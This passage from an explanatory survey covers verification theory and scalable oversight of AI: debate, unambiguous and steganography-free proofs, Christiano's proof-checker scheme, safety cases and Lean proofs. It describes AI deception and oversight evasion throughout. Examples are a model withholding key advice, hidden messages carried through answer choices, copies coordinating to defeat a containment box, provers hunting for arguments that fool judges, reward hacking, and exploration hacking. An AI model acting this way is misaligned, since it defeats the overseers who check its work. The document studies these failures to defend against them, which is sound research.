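*Unexploitable search* (2025), a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, calls this the exploitable search problem. In its example, a deceptive model advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. The post is mainly about tasks where one bad answer does little harm, but many answers chosen with the same aim can be dangerous. It covers both hidden messages and hidden goals, and argues roughly that a model whose answers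 cannot carry many bits will also have difficulty pursuing a hidden goal.

A prover also keeps this freedom when it faces a rival. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can sometimes use different true arguments to reach the same correct verdict.

### Problems with one acceptable answer

The prover has no free choice if only one message can pass, because *N* = 1 and the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The class **UP** contains the problems in NP for which every yes-input has exactly one proof that the verifier accepts. Factoring is an example. If the verifier asks for the prime factors of 8,051 in increasing order, the only acceptable answer is 83, 97.

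Three-colouring is a poor way to limit the prover to one answer, since the prover can always swap the colours. The verifier can prevent this by fixing the colours of two neighbouring regions in advance, but the row of 20 regions still has 2^18 valid colourings. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, point out that for many purposes it is enough that the prover cannot feasibly find a second answer once it has the first.

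Valiant and Vazirani showed in the 1980s how to reduce many solutions to one. Their method adds random constraints, each of which about half the solutions satisfy. Ten such constraints cut 1,024 solutions to one on average. The verifier picks the constraints at random, so if exactly one solution is left, the prover cannot choose which one it is.

Sometimes the constraints eliminate every solution, so the verifier has to draw new ones. A prover that wants a different solution from the one that survived can falsely claim that none did and wait for a draw it prefers. To prevent this, the verifier needs a proof that no solution satisfies the constraints.

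### The first answer in dictionary order

The verifier can ask for a particular solution, such as the first valid colouring in dictionary order, instead of leaving the selection to chance. The prover then has to show that its colouring is valid and that no earlier one is. The verifier can check validity by looking at the borders, but the second claim covers every earlier colouring. There may be exponentially many of these, and nobody knows a short written proof of the claim that works in general.

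A prover can use sum-check to prove that a colouring is the first valid one. A logical formula can express that some other colouring is valid and comes before the one the verifier received, and the prover can convince the verifier that the number of assignments satisfying this formula is 0. But the number of rounds grows with the map, and the prover must be able to count solutions. An NP oracle is enough to find the first colouring, one region at a time, but it is not known to be enough to prove by this method that the colouring is the first.

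*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies when a verifier can settle on one solution more easily. In a pseudodeterministic proof, each input that has a solution has one *canonical* solution, which need not be the first. An honest prover gets the verifier to output it with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest prover does, with probability at least 2/3 the verifier either outputs the canonical solution or rejects. Repetition brings both probabilities close to 1.

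For the hardest problems in NP, such a proof probably needs many rounds. Suppose there were a pseudodeterministic proof with a constant number of rounds for finding satisfying assignments. Goldwasser and colleagues show that unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs, given some trusted advice:

1. Take two formulas and form the statement "at least one of these is satisfiable", which translates into a single formula. If the statement is true, the canonical solution satisfies one of the two formulas. Call that formula the winner. An unsatisfiable formula can never win.
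2. Among all satisfiable formulas of a given length, at least one loses to half or more of the others. Put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest. For formulas written in 20 bits, at most 20 end up on the list.
3. Every satisfiable formula is now either on the list or beats one that is. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, it is enough to show that it is not on the list and loses to every formula there.

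The list depends only on the length of the formulas, so it can serve as advice, along with a sequence of coin tosses that works for every formula of that length. If such proofs existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which most theorists think unlikely. Hemaspaandra and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a single written message.

The same paper gives a constant-round protocol for graph isomorphism, the problem of relabelling the points of one network so that it matches another. Two squares, each with four points joined in a ring, match under eight different relabellings, so an ordinary prover has three bits of free choice. In the new protocol, the prover first sends a description of all the ways in which one network matches itself. To confirm that the description is complete, the verifier repeats a test many times, much like the taste test, in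 which it secretly picks one of two networks, shuffles the labels and asks which one it picked. It must compare on the order of *n*⁴ pairs of networks, but can do so in parallel. The prover then sends any relabelling that makes the two original networks match. The verifier combines this with the confirmed symmetries to work out the first such relabelling in dictionary order, which is the same whichever one the prover sent.

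*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives doubly efficient protocols for problems solvable in polynomial time. The verifier confirms the canonical solution faster than the best known algorithm can find one.

### Unambiguous proofs

A pseudodeterministic proof fixes the verifier's output but can leave the prover a choice of messages. In the protocol for networks, the prover can describe the same symmetries in several ways, and anyone who reads the messages can see which way it chose. To prevent the prover from passing information through this choice, the protocol must allow only one valid message at each step.

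*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020, the full version of their 2016 work) defines an *unambiguous* proof roughly as follows. The protocol prescribes the honest prover's message in every round. Once a prover deviates from these messages, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε over its remaining coin tosses. Unlike soundness, this requirement applies even when the claim is true.

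Sum-check has this property. In the earlier example modulo 97, the true sum was 4 and the honest first message was 2X + 1. Suppose a prover claims this sum but sends the constant polynomial 2 instead. The message passes the first check, because 2 + 2 = 4. But the two polynomials agree only at X = 49, so unless the verifier happens to pick 49, the prover then has to prove a false claim. The prover passes all three rounds with probability at most 3/97, the same bound as for a prover whose original claim was false. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for layered circuits, which is built from sum-checks, is also unambiguous.

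Repetition, the usual way to lower a high error rate, does not work here. A prover that runs 20 copies of the protocol can send the honest messages in 19 and depart from them in one, and it goes undetected as often as in a single run. For sum-check, the verifier can use a larger prime instead.

Unambiguity also conflicts with reading only a few places in a proof. In the FRI example, the first table had 2^22 entries, and one check read two of them. If a prover changes a single entry, that check has about a one in two million chance of detecting the change, and the prover can use the entry's position to send 22 bits to an accomplice who knows the correct table. Reingold and colleagues deal with this by considering only provers whose messages are codewords of an error-correcting code, which rules out such small changes.

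Unambiguity also helps a verifier check many claims at once. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 claims, one of them false. Before the verifier chooses which parts to read, the prover sends a checksum that depends on all 1,000 proofs. If each true claim has only one acceptable proof, the checksum also fixes what the prover must present for the false claim. To present anything else, the prover has to give wrong proofs for true claims as well, and a long enough checksum forces it to do so for many of them. If it gives wrong proofs for 30 claims, a verifier that reads 100 random proofs in full finds at least one wrong proof with probability above 95%.

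This argument fails if true claims have several acceptable proofs, because the prover could choose among them to make the checksum come out right, which could help it get a false claim accepted.

In *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the communication such batches need, which had grown at least in proportion to the number of claims, *k*, in the previous protocol. Their protocol's communication grows only as a power of log *k*, provided that the original verifier's final check is a shallow circuit. This gave them doubly efficient proofs for all computations that use polynomial memory and take at most n^O(√(log *n*/log log *n*)) steps, slightly more than polynomial time. They also cite evidence that comparable batch proofs do not exist for all of NP, where inputs can have many witnesses.

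### Zero knowledge protects the prover

A zero-knowledge proof is guaranteed to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim only if the prover is honest. The guarantee stops a verifier from extracting the prover's secrets, but it doesn't stop a prover from deliberately passing them on in a hidden message.

Zero knowledge depends on the prover having a choice of messages. An honest prover picks its messages at random so that they don't reveal the secret, and the verifier has to accept any it might pick. Reingold and colleagues call such proofs "ambiguous by design".

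Lepinski and colleagues describe an auctioneer who sells several prints from the same etching, one at a time. Bidders submit encrypted bids that only the auctioneer can read. After each sale, the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won, so that nobody learns the price before bidding on the next print. An auctioneer who colludes with one bidder can keep generating proofs with fresh random choices until the first 20 bits of one encode the winning bid. This takes about a million attempts if those bits behave like coin tosses. The accomplice then reads the price from a public proof that every other bidder accepts. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called *steganography*, and Lepinski and colleagues recall a general result that it can be made undetectable wherever messages contain randomness.

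Their remedy confines the randomness to a set-up stage, before anyone knows which claims the prover will have to prove. Each verifier sends the prover a secret message in a sealed envelope, and these messages help determine the prover's keys, so no accomplice can know the secret key as long as one verifier is honest. Afterwards, a claim with only one witness has only one acceptable proof. This restriction to unique witnesses rules out three-colouring, but it allows claims about bids that can be decrypted in only one way. A prover could also promise to derive all its random choices from a fixed seed, but an ordinary verifier could not check that it had done so.

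Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025), in *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, found and repaired a circular step in this construction. They also built a new one that relies on a different assumption, that the learning with errors problem is hard. In their version, anyone who can produce two different proofs of a claim must also know two different witnesses for it.

For interactive protocols, *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) defines security through a game. After the set-up, a dishonest sender receives a random bit and tries to pass it to a receiver while an observer watches. The protocol is secure if the probability that the receiver guesses the bit correctly and the observer accepts the conversation, both together, is at most barely above 1/2, the chance of guessing the bit at random.

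### A game that rewards random choices

None of these remedies suits a request such as "write this program" or "suggest some experiments", because such tasks have a vast number of good answers and nobody can define a canonical one. *Unexploitable search* therefore aims to make the model choose at random among good answers.

The post first considers random hash constraints, which work like those of Valiant and Vazirani. The verifier picks a random function that turns each answer into *k* bits and accepts only answers for which all *k* bits are 0. It raises *k* until the quality of the answers drops, at which point little free choice is left. With *k* = 10, a model can generate good answers until one fits, which takes about 1,000 attempts. But a program of several hundred lines can vary in its spacing, comments and variable names, so *k* may be in the thousands. No known method efficiently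 finds a good answer that meets so many constraints, and at *k* = 1,000 trial and error would take about 10^301 attempts.

Another option is to reward the model directly for variety. Finding the most varied strategy is probably intractable, though, and a model could raise its score by renaming variables at random while still choosing everything important. The post proposes a zero-sum game between two models instead:

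1. Bob picks a rule that flags some answers as bad, and does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer to the task.
3. If Bob's rule does not flag her answer, she wins.
4. If the rule flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged answer that scores about as well.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally good answers and both players have unlimited computing power. Bob's best strategy is to pick one answer at random and flag all the others, so Alice wins only if she gives the one he didn't flag. If she favours some answers, Bob can leave unflagged one that she rarely gives, and she wins even less often. She therefore does best to choose uniformly at random, which means her choice carries no message and serves no hidden goal.

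A random answer may still be a bad one. The post therefore relies on a *symmetric solutions assumption*, that near every bad answer there is a good answer with a similar visible score. This would hold if every bad answer were a good one with a subtle, removable flaw. The post concludes that at least half of Alice's answers are then good, but this follows only if different bad answers have different good neighbours. If there are 1,000 ways to hide a backdoor in the same good program, a uniform choice among the 1,001 versions is almost always bad. The post acknowledges that "near" still needs a precise definition.

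If the players have unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same behaviour as the best possible reward for variety, so any advantage has to come from limiting them. One idea is to limit Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. A rule would flag the answers that become less likely under a base model when the prompt is added. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would not have to randomise the names. But whether the game still works with limited players is an open question, and Bob could collude with Alice if he shares her hidden goal.

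Readers of the post raised three objections. One was that the model in the research adviser example is simply underperforming if people would recognise the problem it leaves out once someone mentioned it, because advice that mentions the problem would score higher. The reply was that some problems are easier for a model to find than to explain, and that a series of steps can prepare a harmful outcome even though no single step looks wrong.

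A second reader argued that the game could make a harmless model worse. If Bob has a rule that flags harmful answers, he probably also has the opposite rule, which flags harmless ones. He would use that opposite rule against an Alice who is always harmless, and she would learn to be harmful about half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's rules have nothing to do with harm. He would gain more against a harmless Alice by demanding something she rarely does, such as using the results of a particular paper. If Alice had a hidden goal, he would demand answers that do not serve it, making it hard for her to pursue that goal across many tasks. But according to the same reply, making harmful answers very rare would require a much stronger assumption, which probably does not hold for backdoors in code.

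The third objection was that a simpler method might work better, namely penalising a model when its actions differ from what a capable person would do next. Harmful choices are often unusual by human standards, so this penalty directly discourages them. But it requires a steady supply of human work and holds back a model that is more capable than people. The reply was that it might indeed be the better method if such work were cheap. One test of the game proposed in the same discussion was to train a model to imitate code with security holes, then see whether playing the game returns their rate to normal.

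### Acting on the verdict alone

A stricter remedy makes the argument's second premise true by hiding the message from the user. Paul Christiano proposed this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where he imagined a hostile AI that can communicate only through a program that checks proofs. A valid proof could still contain text that manipulates whoever reads it, so the program reports only whether the AI has supplied a valid proof. It accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports exactly when that time ends, because the timing of a reply that could arrive at any second would carry up to nine more bits.

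A user can recover a whole proof from such verdicts. The program first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the AI supplies one. It then asks for a proof of that length that starts with 0, and continues symbol by symbol. The program puts each question to a fresh copy of the AI, which is rewarded for a yes and faces destruction after a no. The user ends up with the shortest proof the AI could find, or the first in dictionary order if there are several. Christiano also sketched a faster version with random constraints, which needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols.

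Even if this worked, it would remove only the AI's influence over the answer. Christiano warned that the answer could still be dangerous if most valid answers were, for example if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity.

A more basic weakness of the scheme is that the program verifies only the yes answers, by checking a proof. A no means only that the AI did not supply one. If a copy refuses to give a proof that starts with 0, the search moves on to proofs that start with 1. If every copy refuses unless the proof can still contain a certain message, the search will end at the first proof that contains it. Christiano had reasoned that no copy would accept its own destruction to help the others. Commenters replied that the copies might coordinate anyway, and he later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

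A prover can still refuse to answer under every remedy in this section. If a user asks for proofs of 100 true claims, a prover that can refuse freely can choose among 2^100 patterns of answers and refusals, enough to send 100 bits. If the user drops any prover that refuses more than once, there are 101 patterns, or about 6.7 bits. The user can also put a refused question to a second prover, which helps unless that prover has a reason to refuse the same questions.

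## Which assumptions hold when people supervise stronger models

If a weak verifier can rely on claims from a prover it does not trust, perhaps people can rely on the work of AI models stronger than themselves. This argument needs five premises:

1. The task has a fixed correct answer.
2. The person carries out the check as specified.
3. The limit on accepting false claims holds for every prover, including one that searches for the person's mistakes.
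4. If a claim is true, an honest model can produce a proof of it.
5. Training leads models to play the honest strategy.

The first three assumptions give soundness, and completeness requires the fourth. In a debate, soundness also depends on the fifth, because the verifier relies on one debater to expose the other's lies. With a single prover, the verifier would reject a lie even if the fifth assumption failed.

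### Questions without a fixed answer

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is fair, even if they agree that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Theorems that treat a person as an oracle avoid this problem by defining the right answer as the one that person would give. They guarantee that a program's output matches the person's judgement, including any mistakes or prejudices.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: contested values, biased judgement, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. The last four can cause errors even when a question has a right answer.

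### A verifier that makes mistakes

In the standard theory, the verifier never misreads a number. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. In the simplest version of their model, a person puts *n* checks to a model and accepts its claim only if all of them pass. Three probabilities describe each check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
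- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model has answered.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A check is guaranteed a chance of catching a false claim only if the person makes no mistake, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and all *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^n. A true claim passes a check whenever the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake, so it passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)^n. The checks need not be independent, as long as the limits for each check hold whatever happened in earlier checks.

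Both numbers fall as *n* grows. As in the taste test, repeating the check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim more chances to fail because of a slip. If the person's time is fixed, each check also gets less care.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Freivalds' check on 20 by 20 matrices. The person should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. Each random check has *q* = 1/2, and the example assumes *a* = 0.99 and, with five checks, *c* ≈ 0.99. The table applies their model to reviews that take the same total effort.

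| Review | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |
| Multiplying the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |

Direct multiplication would expose any error if the person did it correctly, but the assumed chance of that in the example is only 93.8%. Nobody has measured these human error rates. If direct multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets.

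For some tasks, no number of random checks can guarantee both that false claims will probably fail and that correct ones will probably pass. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random each time and gets nine checks in ten right. The organiser must require 332 passed checks to bring the maximum chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes all 332 is less than one in 10^15. If the organiser made no mistakes, checking each requirement once would show whether the schedule was correct.

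Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defends an answer and another questions it. The questioning model chooses its own challenges instead of following prescribed checks, so the simulations do not test the theorems. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at separating correct from wrong answers when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same 513 questions, accepting 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

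In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance.

### When the prover picks the argument

Suppose a judge rejects 99% of the false arguments that a model might write. A test on randomly chosen false arguments would put the judge's accuracy at 99%. Now suppose a prover can predict the judge's verdicts. For each false claim, it drafts 500 arguments at random and looks for one that the judge will accept. It finds one with probability 99.3%, because 0.99^500 is about 0.007. If the prover submits only arguments that it predicts the judge will accept, the judge is wrong about every argument it sees.

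A prover could learn to predict the judge's verdicts from a record of its past decisions. Even without planning to, a model that is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its argument learns to write the kinds of false argument that this judge accepts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that this pressure concentrates an AI's research mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a similar failure in models trained on their own verdicts, without reference answers.

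An average success rate is therefore weak evidence for or against the third premise. For debate, a more suitable measure is the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Automatic filters have a related weakness. Under cryptographic assumptions, a 2025 result shows that a filter with much less computing power than the model cannot, in general, block all harmful behaviour by filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

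Debaters also influence which question finally reaches the judge. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that people may be wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally meet, yet wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters steer towards. The debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that small share.

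His partial remedy lets Bob, the debater who disputes the claim, mark up to a fixed share of all questions, say 1%, and replace the judge's answer to any of them. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any 1% of questions. The verifier uses rewinding to keep Bob consistent about which questions he has marked, and samples questions to check that he has not marked too many.

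In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the share of human errors when many questions have no independent source of right answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could give some indication, and that developers could also raise the assumed share until the method stopped being useful, then lower it a little. Wei Dai also worried that Bob could mark every question relevant to the claim, since these might make up a tiny fraction of all questions. Alice would then have no way to defend a true claim that she could not prove by herself.

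Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 1% of false arguments, the majority errs on about 0.03%. A prover then needs about 15,500 random drafts to have a 99% chance of finding an argument that fools the majority, compared with about 460 for a single judge or for three judges who all make the same mistakes.

Model judges often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors within juries of identical models, where 1 would mean the judges always err together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and around 0.7 for stronger MiniMax models.

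### Experiments with human and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical topics (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026). About half began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Some read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. These readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (guessing would give 50%). Others questioned a single model that argued for an assigned statement, a set-up called consultancy. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

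Pooling the judges' separate verdicts helped further. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve on the verdicts people had reached alone.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average performance. The results do not show how judges would cope with a debater free to look for the false claims people most readily believe.

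*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the third premise, because its models trained against the judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without learning from experience. When the solver trained alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not decline in the same way. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

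This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. However, the limit also excludes some valid objections that need more than 150 words.

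In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them with the whole problem and the proposed answer in view. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. With only five pairs tested, it is still a hypothesis that the critic's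 advantage and the judge's checking explain when a critic helps.

Some earlier experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judges answered questions about it without seeing the text. Debate can help in such cases just by revealing the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

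The judges may also know things that the models do not. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple assistance helps people supervise models. They found that the human evaluators' extra knowledge had probably contributed to the good results. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

### From a correct protocol to a safe model

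Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In their example, an agent does AI research in an isolated datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and then sends back a paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

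1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are almost always correct.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developer continues to train the agent on its actual work.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A theorem can show that a suitable equilibrium exists and that its answers match those of an ideal process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument, but it cannot show that this process would find the truth. People may share a bias, or a debater may use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, which nobody may notice if each judge sees only a single final question.

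Honest debaters may also be unable to defend some true answers, which would violate the fourth premise. A model may have learned from many examples to recognise a promising experiment without being able to justify its choice step by step. A sound but long argument may look just like an obfuscated one. The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate, which helps little if many true answers have only unstable arguments.

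The fifth premise fails if a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Its reward would level off, and training would appear complete. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say they do not know how to rule it out. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then drops noticeably, the two had not reached an equilibrium.

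The fourth claim in the safety case depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, takes 1,000 actions per run, and needs ten bad actions in the same run to sabotage the research. If errors were independent, this would happen about once in nine million runs. But an agent that made no errors in 99 runs and got 100 actions wrong in the next would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre after each run to make coordination harder, though they note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

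The argument also does not cover uses where a single error could be catastrophic. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think a developer could make a strong case with existing techniques, even for the research agent.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Many of these difficulties disappear when a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean. Whether each step follows from the rules has a fixed answer, and a program checks it the same way every time, so nobody has to know whether training made the model honest. Eloquence has no effect on the program, and a prover that drafts a million faulty proofs gains nothing unless the checker has a bug. Models can now produce such proofs for major results, including the exponent of matrix multiplication and the Unique Games Conjecture.

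One gap remains because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the result must also be a natural number. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

Similar mistakes can occur outside mathematics. Suppose an organiser wants a schedule without clashes, and a model translates this as "sessions with the same speaker start at different times". If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, a valid proof can confirm that the schedule meets the formal requirement, even though Lee cannot attend both sessions in full.

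A formal statement can also be accurate but narrower than the published result. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about matrix multiplication leaves out circuits with division.

A person has to judge whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, and can make mistakes, though this is usually a much smaller task than checking the proof. The Lean version of the Unique Games proof fills hundreds of files, but the reader has to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses. A person can also write the statement before the model begins. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can search for a statement that it can prove and that the reader will mistake for the intended one.
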